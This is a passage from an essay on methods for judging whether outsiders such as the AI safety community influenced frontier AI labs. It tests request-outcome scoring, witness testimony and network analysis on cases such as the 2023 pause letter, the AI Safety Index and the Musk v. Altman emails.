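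This doesn't establish that money hurts, because the relationship with preference attainment was no longer significant when Oeri and colleagues replaced the political budget with the number of staff who follow politics, or with the total budget. They also suggest that the authorities may have written the wishes of rich organisations into the first drafts, so that parliament could only remove them. The same could happen at a lab. If the score starts from the published proposal, an adviser who settled the main points with the chief executive before publication will score badly, while a latecomer who endorses the finished draft will score well.

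### A baseline above zero

In the Swiss data, 61% of the nearly 5,000 comparisons between a request and an outcome were matches, but more than half of the organisations in the survey were never named as influential. A group that got six of its ten requests from the Swiss parliament did about as well as the average participant, and that alone does not show that it caused those six decisions.

Groups can also get what they want without lobbying. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a study in the *Policy Studies Journal*, used a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, including leaders of organisations that lobbied little or not at all. Larger organisations reported that policy matched their goals more often, even when they lobbied little. On Covid-19 policy, business groups and economically important sectors also had an advantage. These findings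 fit the idea of structural power, but the leaders were judging their own success, so part of the difference may be that large organisations are easier to satisfy.

Silent groups are still an imperfect baseline, because some of them gain from other people's lobbying. Junk and Hanegraaff, in *Are active lobbyists more satisfied with policy outcomes than free riders?*, describe this as a collective action problem, where some organisations spend resources and others benefit without doing any work. If an AI safety group kept quiet in 2023 and liked the policies labs published that autumn, another group's lobbying may have led to those policies.

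The baseline, meaning the chance that a lab would have acted without being asked, differs from request to request. It is high when a request also serves the lab's commercial interest or when the lab's staff already favour it. If a nonprofit made ten requests and a lab granted six, but would have done five of those things anyway, the nonprofit can claim credit for one. Nobody has a table of these baselines, but an investigator can approximate them by asking informed people, before the decision, how likely the lab is to do each thing unprompted, or by looking at similar labs that received no request.

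### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter is convenient for scoring because it is public, dated and partly precise, and the six months set a deadline. The table leaves out requests that only governments could grant, such as a moratorium if the labs refused to pause.

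| Request to the labs | State of affairs on 22 September 2023 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months | No lab had announced such a pause | 0 |
| Make the pause public and verifiable, and include all key actors | There was no pause | 0 |
| Develop shared safety protocols with outside experts, under independent audit | Anthropic's RSP was three days old; it drew on work with ARC Evals, but other labs did not share it | ½ |
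| Help policymakers build oversight, including watermarks for AI output | Several companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House, watermarking among them | ½ |

That makes one point out of four, or 25%. The figure depends heavily on how the scorer divides the letter. The labs get one point out of three if the pause and its terms count as one request, and one out of six if "public", "verifiable" and "all key actors" each count separately. Dür raises a related problem, that a group which wins on only a fifth of its issues may have won on every issue it cared about. Here, by contrast, the signatories got nothing on the pause, which they cared about most.

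Compared with the baseline, neither half point shows that the letter changed a decision. Amodei and Christiano were discussing thresholds for scaling in late 2022, months before the letter, so Anthropic would probably have published something like its RSP anyway. The White House commitments are harder to judge, because officials may have been responding to public alarm that the letter had helped to create, or to the sudden popularity of chatbots, which had already alarmed people.

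The table omits Altman's statement at an MIT event in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He was correcting a claim in an earlier version of the letter, and his remark reads like a description of OpenAI's existing schedule rather than a pause prompted by the letter.

The pause scores zero, but the letter could still have had some influence. A lab might have delayed a training run from May to July, or hired more safety staff to answer its critics, and neither would change the score. Detecting this influence would require the labs' training schedules from before and after the letter, which the labs have not published.

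Moving the deadline changes the result again, because a scorer who can wait indefinitely will find a match for almost any request. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All of this was conditional on several well-funded companies, in several countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The 2023 letter set similar terms, but its signatories wanted a pause to begin immediately, whereas the labs would begin one only if the terms were met. Over three years, many other things could also have influenced the labs, including the arrival of models that could find and exploit software flaws without human guidance.

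### Scorecards as a series of requests

The Future of Life Institute has since turned to a more regular form of pressure. Its AI Safety Index grades companies on their safety practices, and the institute says it aims to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". A panel of outside experts grades each company in six domains, and the institute averages the grades. Four editions have appeared, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Each includes recommendations, so in principle an investigator can use the next edition to check what companies did about them.

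| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The changes in grades are a poor measure of changes in conduct. A C+ starts at 2.3, which OpenAI missed by 0.02, and Meta got a D+ by the same margin. Between the two editions, the Future of Life Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new member joined the panel of seven. The panellists choose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's fall reflects a change in its conduct. The institute also concedes that it relies mainly on public information and can't verify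 what companies claim. A lab can therefore improve its grade by disclosing more without otherwise changing its conduct.

Individual requests are more informative than grades. The clearest example, though the least important, is the institute's request that each company fill in a questionnaire. No company would have answered without being asked, so every reply is an effect of the request. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies replied for the December 2025 edition. Five of nine replied for the next, but xAI, which had replied before, did not. Its grade also fell, though neither fact establishes why it stopped replying.

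The Future of Life Institute also wants companies to publish fuller safety frameworks, and by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated theirs. However, the institute notes that American and European compliance deadlines were approaching, and the companies would have published most of the same documents to meet them without any scorecard. Counting all five as successes would therefore overstate the institute's influence.

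On promises to pause, the labs did the opposite of what outsiders asked. Reviewers for the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. The institute now asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change. Anthropic kept a duty to report on risks, so outside criticism may have prevented a fuller retreat, but only an earlier draft with fewer commitments would be evidence of that.

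### Requests that can't be scored, and requests that are too easy

The July 2026 edition contains 30 recommendations, which vary widely in how easy they are to score. One is that OpenAI should remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the risks of its models. Readers will be able to check this in OpenAI's next policy. Another is that Anthropic should "treat prevention as seriously as interpretability/detection", and fair-minded scorers could disagree about whether it does. Vague requests favour whoever scores them, and in claims of influence this is often the group that made the request.

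Groups also choose what to ask for, which affects how influential they appear. The institute's web page introduces its recommendations as ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". That is sensible if the aim is to get something done, but it also means that some of the recommendations have a high baseline. A group that asks for far more than any lab will do appears to have little influence, even if it shifts the whole debate. Dür describes a version of the method that compares actors in pairs and gives the point to the one whose position was closer to the outcome. Applied to the 1992 climate convention, it assigned the United States substantially less influence than the European Union or Japan, possibly because the method penalises extreme positions. The same rule would rank the organisers of the pause letter below someone who had asked for a minor change.

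People who list outsiders' requests afterwards tend to remember the ones that labs granted (a form of survivorship bias). Writing the list in advance limits this bias. Anyone can do this now with the 30 recommendations, and can also estimate how likely the company is to adopt each one anyway.

The shortage of labs is harder to fix. Some errors cancel out in a large sample, and the Swiss researchers had thousands of comparisons. The index covers nine companies, four of which received the same request, to publish a full safety framework. Suppose three leading labs each had an even chance of doing what was requested even if nobody had asked. If they decided independently, all three would do it one time in eight. If they follow each other, or all respond to the same law, all three could do it as often as one time in two.

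## Interviews, memoirs and court evidence

Comparing requests with outcomes can't show why a lab acted, but the people who made the decision may know. In the attributed influence method, researchers ask participants and observers how much a group mattered. Dür considers this comparatively easy and says it covers every channel, because a witness can take both private dinners and newspaper campaigns into account.

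The answers measure what witnesses believe, and a sincere witness can be wrong. "Very influential" could also mean any of the five claims from exposure to result, since surveys seldom ask what the group changed. When a witness rates a group across many issues, the rating is an average, which can hide that the group changed one decision and had no effect on twenty others.

### Ranking witnesses

Dür quotes Loomis and Cigler, two scholars of American lobbying, who say that groups claim impact while decision-makers make "equally vociferous claims of freedom from any outside influence". If everyone did this, the useful statements would be the reluctant ones, such as a manager admitting that an outsider changed his mind or a campaigner admitting that she made no difference.

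But people don't always have those incentives. Dür notes that a group may play down its influence so that its opponents don't organise against it, and that a rival may exaggerate the group's influence to provoke a public backlash. In European trade policy, campaigning organisations complain that business has all the influence, and business lobbyists complain about the campaigners. Labs sometimes gain by crediting outsiders, as Anthropic did when it wanted competitors to adopt a scheme that seemed to come from a third party. And many people in the AI safety community think it shameful to have sped up AI, so their denials of influence can be self-serving too.

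So an investigator has to ask what each speaker stood to gain from the statement, as well as who was speaking and how long after the event. A rough order, from strongest to weakest, would be:

1. A decision-maker's private message from the time of the decision, giving the outsider's argument as a reason.
2. A decision-maker's later statement that is specific and costs him something.
3. An outsider's own notes or messages from the time, which are good evidence of access and of what she asked for, but weak evidence of why the lab acted.
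4. A later statement by either side that suits the speaker.
5. The opinion of someone who was not there.

Experts belong in the last group more often than one might expect. Dür warns that a few famous cases can bias their judgement, and that they may repeat claims from other studies or widely held beliefs.

### What memory does to a story

Even an honest witness can mislead. Dür, citing the psychologist Daniel Schacter, writes that people forget, read what they know now back into the past, and make a story out of unconnected events.

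Hindsight can make a conversation seem more important than it was, and this is a particular danger with AI because the subject has become so much more important. Someone who now runs an AI company may remember a 2012 party conversation about superhuman machines as a turning point, when at the time it might have been only a pleasant oddity. An interviewer can guard against this by asking what the witness was planning in the month before the conversation and whom they told about it in the month after. If the witness told nobody and changed no plans, the conversation probably came to seem important only later.

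Interviewers can counter forgetting by tying questions to events with known dates, such as a product launch or a change of job. The witness should first tell the story unaided and only then see the documents, because a person who has just read an old email tends to remember whatever is in it. The interviewer keeps both the account given before seeing the documents and the one given after.

Stories that link unconnected events are the hardest to detect because they are the most convincing. Amodei's memory that ARC Evals announced its framework before Anthropic published a policy is a small example. A larger one comes from *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, who interviewed hundreds of people for it, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. The book opens at a dinner in November 2023, where the investor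 Peter Thiel warned Altman that apocalyptic thinking about AI had spread too far within OpenAI. The board was already moving against Altman and soon fired him. In Hagey's account, as summarised in *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey* on Pedro Doria's wiki, the board worried mainly about Altman's power and how little it could oversee him. A guest at the dinner could therefore report Thiel's warning truthfully and still be wrong to conclude that the doomsayers got Altman fired.

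### Did Yudkowsky help to start DeepMind and OpenAI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. He believes that building superhuman AI with today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, but people credit or blame him for helping to start two of the companies most likely to build it.

The best-known witness is Altman, who wrote on Twitter on 3 February 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few people would discuss the idea, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's newsletter article *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post and treats it as part of a public quarrel between the two men. Later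 that month, Yudkowsky warned on a podcast that AI might soon kill everyone, and Altman posted a photo that seemed to show the two of them together, which the article interprets as Altman's retort.

Altman's tone makes his admission much weaker evidence than such admissions usually are. Decision-makers usually like to seem independent, so crediting an outsider tends to go against their own interest. But telling a man who wants to stop AI that he has sped it up more than anyone reads like a taunt, and it does Altman no harm. He also ended the list with "etc.", which suggests he wasn't trying to write a careful history.

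Altman's taunt about Yudkowsky needed some truth in it to hurt. Altman knew first-hand why he had started OpenAI, but he was repeating what he had heard about DeepMind's funding. Suppose an investigator gives a 20% probability to the claim that Altman would not have started OpenAI without Yudkowsky. The alternative is that Altman had read Yudkowsky with interest and would have started it anyway. She estimates a 30% chance that Altman would write such a post in the first case and a 15% chance in the second. The post then raises the probability of the claim from 20% to about 33%. It is much better evidence that Altman had read Yudkowsky.

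In December 2022, Yudkowsky wrote to Altman that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. If he is right, he had no access to Altman in 2015, and any influence must have passed through his writing or other people. Thiel is an obvious candidate for an intermediary, since the Washington Free Beacon describes him as a mentor to both men.

The credit loses its joking tone as people repeat it. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, quotes "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" as evidence of his influence, which it calls undeniable, and doesn't mention the quarrel. One forum user also wrote that, by Yudkowsky's own admission, his main achievement was helping both labs come into existence. Another replied that he vaguely remembered something like that, but could recall only a different post, about Elon Musk.

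The journalist who wrote the profile says that employees of top AI companies routinely tell him, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. Their embarrassment makes this more believable. It is evidence that Yudkowsky persuaded individuals, although a reporter writing about him doesn't hear from the employees who have never read him.

### The introduction to Thiel

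The evidence on DeepMind concerns a single event, so it is easier to check. According to the profile, Yudkowsky introduced the company's founders to Thiel in 2010, and Thiel became its first major investor. millicosm gives the steps in *Book Review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about DeepMind. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders, went to America to look for their first funding. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to surpass humans, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

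These accounts agree, though they may all come from the same few people. They support the claim that the founders gained access to Thiel. They don't support the popular claim that Yudkowsky helped to found DeepMind, because the founders were already raising money for it when he made the introduction. He may have changed when they got the money and from whom. But the founders had crossed an ocean to meet investors and had gone to the one conference where investors shared their interest, so they might have reached Thiel another way.

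Hagey's *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* describes Yudkowsky as a strong influence on Thiel's early investments in AI and an inspiration to one of DeepMind's founders. That influence would count as persuasion, and in the founder's case it would have come before DeepMind existed. Hagey also traces part of the idea for OpenAI to conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress.

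Accounts of a lab's history can exaggerate a funder's role. A forum commenter wrote that Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much AI safety work, funded DeepMind. Tallinn replied that this was "moderately misleading", because he had taken no part in the first round and his fund, which invested in the second and third, ended up with about 1% of the company. The commenter agreed that the sentence made the two men look like the main backers from the start, and edited it. Tallinn's motive is hard to judge, since a small role means less credit for DeepMind's successes and less blame for the race that followed. His correction is convincing because it could be checked against the company's share register.

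In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, Altman gave a reason for starting OpenAI that he left out of his post. The email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, says he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had decided that almost certainly nobody could. He thought it would therefore be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before.

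Altman was trying to recruit Musk, who feared Google, so the email may not give all of Altman's reasons. But it suggests another way Yudkowsky could have been "critical". If his introduction got DeepMind its money, and DeepMind's progress inside Google frightened Altman and Musk into starting a competitor, then Yudkowsky contributed to OpenAI's founding by helping to create its rival. He could have had this effect even if nobody at OpenAI agreed with him about anything.

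| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's post, 2023 | Altman had met Yudkowsky's ideas, and they interested him in AGI | Whether he would have started OpenAI anyway |
| Yudkowsky's post, 2022 | He had no personal access to Altman | Influence through writing or through Thiel |
| Introduction to Thiel (DT Next, millicosm) | DeepMind's founders gained access to an investor | Whether they would have found the money elsewhere |
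| Hagey on Thiel and a DeepMind founder | Persuasion of both | Which decisions it changed |
| Tallinn's correction | His fund invested, but not in the first round | What the later money made possible |
| Altman's email, May 2015 | A rival explanation, fear of Google | Where his worry about AI came from |

### Emails from Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI and was one of its first donors. In the lawsuit that came to trial in April 2026, he accused Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. The jury found for OpenAI in May. The founders' emails are much more useful than the verdict for studying influence, because the founders wrote them years before they had any reason to argue about who had persuaded whom.

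One group of exhibits in the Musk v. Altman case is an example of strong evidence of influence. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) describes how Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of OpenAI's first announcement in December 2015. The published text stayed close to Musk's draft, so an investigator can trace his wording from his proposal to the organisation's decision. However, Musk was not an outsider. He was paying for much of the project, and Altman had reason to keep him happy.

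The exhibits can also correct recollections. In a post replying to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) recalled that Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. This fits an October 2015 email that Field describes, in which Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment. OpenAI's account of openness fits less well. It claimed Musk had understood that the mission didn't imply open-sourcing AGI, but in November 2015 he proposed calling the lab "Freemind" to suggest digital intelligence that would be "freely available to all".

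### The essay and the reply

OpenAI's evidence for Musk's consent was an exchange from 2 January 2016, one of the few public records of a lab's leaders answering an argument from a blog. The blog, Slate Star Codex, had published an essay called "Should AI Be Open?" on 17 December 2015, days after OpenAI's founding. Internal Tech Emails (2026), a newsletter that collects correspondence from public records, reproduces the exchange as it appears in the trial record.

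Hassabis emailed Musk at 10:12 a.m. US Central time to congratulate him on landing a rocket. He added that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and he linked to the essay, which he was sure Musk had already seen. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues six minutes later. At 11:06 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves extremely fast once it reaches a certain level. In his summary, the essay argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

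Sutskever didn't dispute this. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. In brackets he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly the medium term. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later, 59 minutes after the exchange began.

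Sutskever certainly read the essay, since he summarised it, but it may have either persuaded him or only prompted him to write down what he already thought. The evidence for persuasion is that his conclusion follows directly from the essay's argument, and that he accepted the argument in an email to colleagues, where he had no outsider to flatter. Musk may have changed his mind too, given his "Freemind" email from less than two months earlier.

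More of the evidence suggests that the view came before the essay. In June 2015, Altman proposed that the foundation own the technology and that five governors decide how to use it in doubtful cases. In October he suggested a Safety Board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. So the founders had planned to withhold some things before the essay existed. Sutskever's definition of "Open" doesn't depend on the idea of a hard takeoff, and he is unlikely to have had a new interpretation of the organisation's name ready within an hour if he had only just abandoned a principle. Musk may have seen no conflict either, because an AI can be freely available to use while its design stays secret.

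The speed proves less than it seems to, because the essay had been online for 16 days. If Sutskever read it in December, he had plenty of time to change his mind before Hassabis wrote. A message from Sutskever about openness, sent before 17 December, would largely settle whether the essay influenced him. If he already expected OpenAI to become more closed, the essay can't have given him the idea. If he wanted permanent openness, the essay becomes the most likely cause of the change. Altman's emails are a weaker substitute, since the two may have disagreed.

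The exchange is not evidence that the essay changed what OpenAI did. Sutskever recommended no change for the time being, for a reason unrelated to safety, and Musk had written in December that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. When OpenAI did become less open, its leaders had other motives to consider. In an October 2022 email to the board, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Altman said he expected releasing a model to discourage others from publishing equally powerful ones, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". If he weighed releases by their effect on competitors, safety arguments alone don't fully explain why OpenAI became less open.

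### What a trial leaves out

Lawyers choose court evidence to win a case. In the main text of its 2024 post, OpenAI ended its quotation from Sutskever's email before the clause about recruitment, which would have reminded readers that the founders meant to share everything for years. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) ended the quotation at the same place. Neither included the essay that Sutskever was answering. The essay was irrelevant to the dispute over Musk's consent, but it makes the email relevant to a study of outside influence.

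Trials also cover only what the parties dispute. Field's list from the first days of the trial has nine exhibits, numbered as high as 388, about money, control, staff and the wording of the mission. None of her summaries mentions Yudkowsky, but this is only weak evidence that he didn't matter, because neither Musk nor OpenAI had anything to gain by proving that an essayist had inspired them. The lawyers had little reason to ask Sutskever what he had thought on 16 December 2015.

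Conversations are missing from the record too. Musk's email of November 2015 begins by mentioning a "great call" with Brockman, but no record of what they said survives. Even careful meeting notes are written by someone with a side. In August 2017 Shivon Zilis, Musk's chief of staff, sent him a list of seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever had left open, including whether he required absolute control. Her notes are far better evidence than anyone's memory of that meeting nine years later, but she was writing for Musk, and Brockman and Sutskever were worried about him.

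Court testimony has one advantage over a podcast interview, because the other side can cross-examine the witness. But witnesses can misremember in either setting, and they have more at stake in court. Managers who have seen their colleagues' messages read out in court will probably write less down, so future investigators may have fewer emails and have to rely more on interviews.

### Designing an interview

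A good interview about influence focuses on one decision. A specific question, such as "Why thirty days?", gets an answer that someone else can check, rather than the general impression people tend to give when asked "How influential is the safety community at your company?"

The interviewer should ask about rival causes before naming the outsider. In the invented case of the lab that adopted a thirty-day testing period, she would first ask the head of policy what led to it, then ask about customers, rules the lab expected, earlier incidents and what the staff already wanted, and mention the essay last. If she mentions it first, a polite interviewee will agree that it helped. Suppose he would agree with probability 0.9 if the essay had changed the decision and 0.6 if it had not. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If he would bring up the essay unprompted with probability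 0.4 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, an unprompted mention has a likelihood ratio of 8. His failure to mention it would be only weak evidence against the essay's influence, because people forget where they got their ideas.

The investigator should also interview both sides, separately and before they can compare their stories. Dür warns against relying on whoever is easiest to reach, such as European Commission officials in Brussels who have a stake in one version of events. At a lab, the easiest people to reach are the spokesman and the former employee who already gives talks about it. People who opposed the decision are harder to find but more useful, because they may remember which argument they lost to. Someone who has worked on both sides, as Karnofsky has, can describe each from the inside, but their current employer may influence what they say.

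Interviewers should follow up each answer by asking for a document, such as a draft, a calendar entry or a message in which a manager told a colleague about a lunch with an outsider. Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* shows how much such documents can add. Before publishing it, he sent a draft to an outside researcher, who later made his comments public and marked what Altman had cut and added. The researcher thought that Altman had loosened some sentences to leave room for other views, sometimes including the researcher's own, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his mind on the main disagreements. This is evidence that the researcher had access to Altman and perhaps a small effect on the wording, but it suggests that he did not persuade him. The account is more credible because readers can compare the versions themselves and because the researcher claimed less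 influence than he could have.

Interviewers can also ask about a proposal that the lab ignored. If the manager says it was very influential too, his praise for the first proposal is weak evidence.

### When the community interviewed itself

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews published in 2024 by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR AI, shows how much good will can achieve without such checks. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer asked 17 experts how AI might go wrong, what their community should do, and which mistakes it had made. The interviews were semi-structured, so everyone got roughly the same questions, though the interviewer changed the wording as the project went on.

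The answers about mistakes also attribute influence to the community, but harmful influence. Common themes included that the community had supported the leading AI companies and so fed a race between them, that it had ignored policy for too long, and that it had argued for an unhelpful pause. There was no consensus, and interviewees stressed quite different things. They could know at first hand that people in their community had funded, advised or joined the labs. That doesn't establish whether the labs would have raced anyway, which was not on the interviewer's list of questions.

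For one of the standard questions, respondents had to imagine a world in which AI would have caused a catastrophe without the community's efforts, and explain what the community had done to prevent it. This is a reasonable way to collect strategies, but the answers can't be evidence of what the community has achieved, because respondents had to assume that its efforts had succeeded.

The interviewer acknowledges several limits. If four people held a view, the other thirteen didn't necessarily reject it, since not every subject came up in every conversation. The interviewer chose people for their variety, their seniority and how easy they were to reach, and all of them already took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Many of them criticised MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation. The interviewer approached several people there, but none was available, so the results include the criticisms without a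 reply from MIRI.

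## Networks of colleagues, friends and funders

Witnesses forget things and choose what to tell, but ties between people often leave records, such as a joint paper, a grant or an old employer on a CV. Researchers who study social networks use these records to map who is connected to whom and measure each person's position in the network. The map can show that an outsider had a way to reach a decision-maker at a lab. It is much weaker evidence that the outsider changed the decision-maker's mind, because people tend to befriend those who already agree with them.

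### What a network study records

The investigator first decides whom to include in the network. If she starts with people who write AI safety papers, she will miss most of a lab's managers, who seldom write any. If she instead asks a lab's staff whom they know, she reaches the managers but depends on the staff's memory and willingness to answer. Even a simple headcount raises the question of whom to include. When *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated how many people work in the field, a commenter asked why the count included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

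She also has to decide what counts as a tie.

| Tie | Where to find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Published papers | Leaves out people who don't publish |
| Acknowledgements | Thanks and footnotes | Authors thank people out of courtesy |
| Former employer | CVs and online profiles | Two people at a large company may never have met |
| Grant | Funders' and recipients' records | Doesn't show which side influenced the other |
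| Shared office | Leases and seating plans | Labs rarely publish them |
| Friendship or marriage | Interviews and press reports | Outsiders mostly learn about famous people |

The simplest measure of someone's position is degree, the number of ties she has. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to ties with people who are themselves well connected. Betweenness centrality is the share of the shortest chains between other people that include her. Someone with high betweenness is often a broker, who links groups that would otherwise have little contact.

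Degree and betweenness can differ a lot. An engineer with forty friends who all know each other has a high degree but low betweenness, since none of them needs him to reach the others. The researcher in the invented case might know only three people at the lab, but if nobody else at her nonprofit knows anyone there, every chain between the nonprofit and the lab runs through her. Her position gives her access but isn't evidence that she used it.

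### What researchers have mapped so far

No published study seems to have mapped the ties between the AI safety community and decision-makers at frontier labs and compared those ties with the labs' decisions. The closest is *What holds AI safety together*, a forum post by a team of social science PhD students including Anna Thieser. It maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The team chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark works, and checked their selection against four expert reading lists.

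Each paper created a tie between every pair of its authors, weighted 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors. The weight is 1 for a two-author paper and 1/3 for a ten-author paper. The formula reduces the effect of long author lists but doesn't remove it, since someone on a 101-author paper still gets 100 ties of 0.1, which add up to 10.

More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network, in which academic and company authors formed distinct clusters. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the most papers but ranked far below elite universities on eigenvector centrality, so the team described the labs as insular. The main brokers were people who had listed different affiliations on different papers, most of whom had changed jobs mid-career. They made up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness.

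Part of this last result follows from the method. An author with only one paper can't be counted as a mover, because movers have different affiliations on different papers. She can't be counted as a broker either, because her co-authors are already tied to each other, so no shortest chain between two other authors runs through her. Authors with many papers will therefore tend to be counted as both. Comparing movers with other authors who wrote the same number of papers would show how much of the brokerage comes from changing jobs.

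Commenters on the post objected mainly to the sample. One listed fellowship programmes whose papers would probably bring the total to 400 or 500. The team agreed that these programmes, which borrow mentors from labs and universities, could make universities look more central than they are, for instance if fellows give their graduate school as their affiliation. The team also said that it was studying "collaboration structure rather than influence". A lab's managers may meet outsiders informally even if its staff seldom write papers with them.

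Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a much larger sample of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They mapped the divide between researchers on AI safety and researchers on AI ethics, who work on present harms such as bias, so their results don't measure the community's ties to labs. But they compared their map with random ones, which a study of labs would also need to do.

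Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, safety or ethics, and that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the camps. Most of that concentration comes from a few extremely well-connected authors who would be brokers between almost any two groups. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and assigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. They also call the links between the camps fragile, because removing the 100 best-connected authors cuts the top 1%'s share to zero, but the same happens with random labels.

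Similarly, finding that five people connect the safety community to Anthropic would mean little without knowing how many people connect Anthropic to other groups of the same size, such as academic linguists or former Google engineers.

Other studies cover careers and money. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) trace how staff moved between AI companies, for example in the founding of xAI, but they aim to explain how today's AI products came about, not what outsiders contributed. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matches 519 evaluations in 75 system cards (labs' published reports on their models) with the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. The labs ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. Some of the outside evaluators received money from the developers whose models they helped to test.

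A lab that gives an evaluator a grant could gain influence over it. An evaluator that depends on the lab's money may ask for less, and comparing its requests with outcomes would then make it look more powerful than it is.

### Why friends agree

In a hypothetical lab of 200 employees, 100 have friends or former colleagues in the AI safety community. Of those 100, 80 were already worried about AI risk before they formed those ties. Of the other 100, 20 are worried. The lab is considering outside testing, which 70% of worried employees and 10% of the others support, whether or not they have outside ties.

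| | With outside ties | Without outside ties |
|---|---|---|
| Worried employees | 80 | 20 |
| Other employees | 20 | 80 |
| Worried employees who back the policy | 56 | 14 |
| Other employees who back the policy | 2 | 8 |
| Total support | 58% | 22% |

Support is 36 percentage points higher among employees with outside ties, although the ties have no effect on anyone. Homophily produces the whole gap.

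Real persuasion could produce the same table. Suppose only 20 people in each group were worried at first, and outside friends then convinced 60 more in the first group. A survey taken afterwards would again find 80 worried employees in the first group and 20 in the second, with support at 58% and 22%. In this case, the ties would have caused the whole gap.

A third possibility is that something in their shared surroundings affects both friends. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) defines this as the tendency of people with ties to share exposures that could affect their outcomes. In AI safety, the shared exposure might be a forum or a career adviser. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the community sustains itself, lists online forums and career advice among the community's core sites. An engineer might get both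 his job at a lab and his worry about AI from the same adviser, then make friends with others from the same programme.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that this is a general problem. Data on people's friendships and behavior can't separate homophily, social influence and the effects of personal traits without a strong assumption, either that the investigator knows the form influence takes or that she has measured all the relevant traits. Shalizi and Thomas also showed that one-sided friendships can't identify a causal effect, though researchers often use them to infer influence. For example, if Ann names Ben as a friend but Ben doesn't name Ann, Ben's behavior may predict Ann's better than Ann's predicts Ben's even when neither influences the other.

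The investigator needs to know how worried employees were before they made outside friends. Comparing employees who are equally worried now isn't enough. In the example, worried employees support the policy at the same rate with or without outside friends, so the gap in support disappears in that comparison. It would also disappear in the version with real persuasion, where the friends raised support by making employees more worried, and she would wrongly conclude that the friends had no effect.

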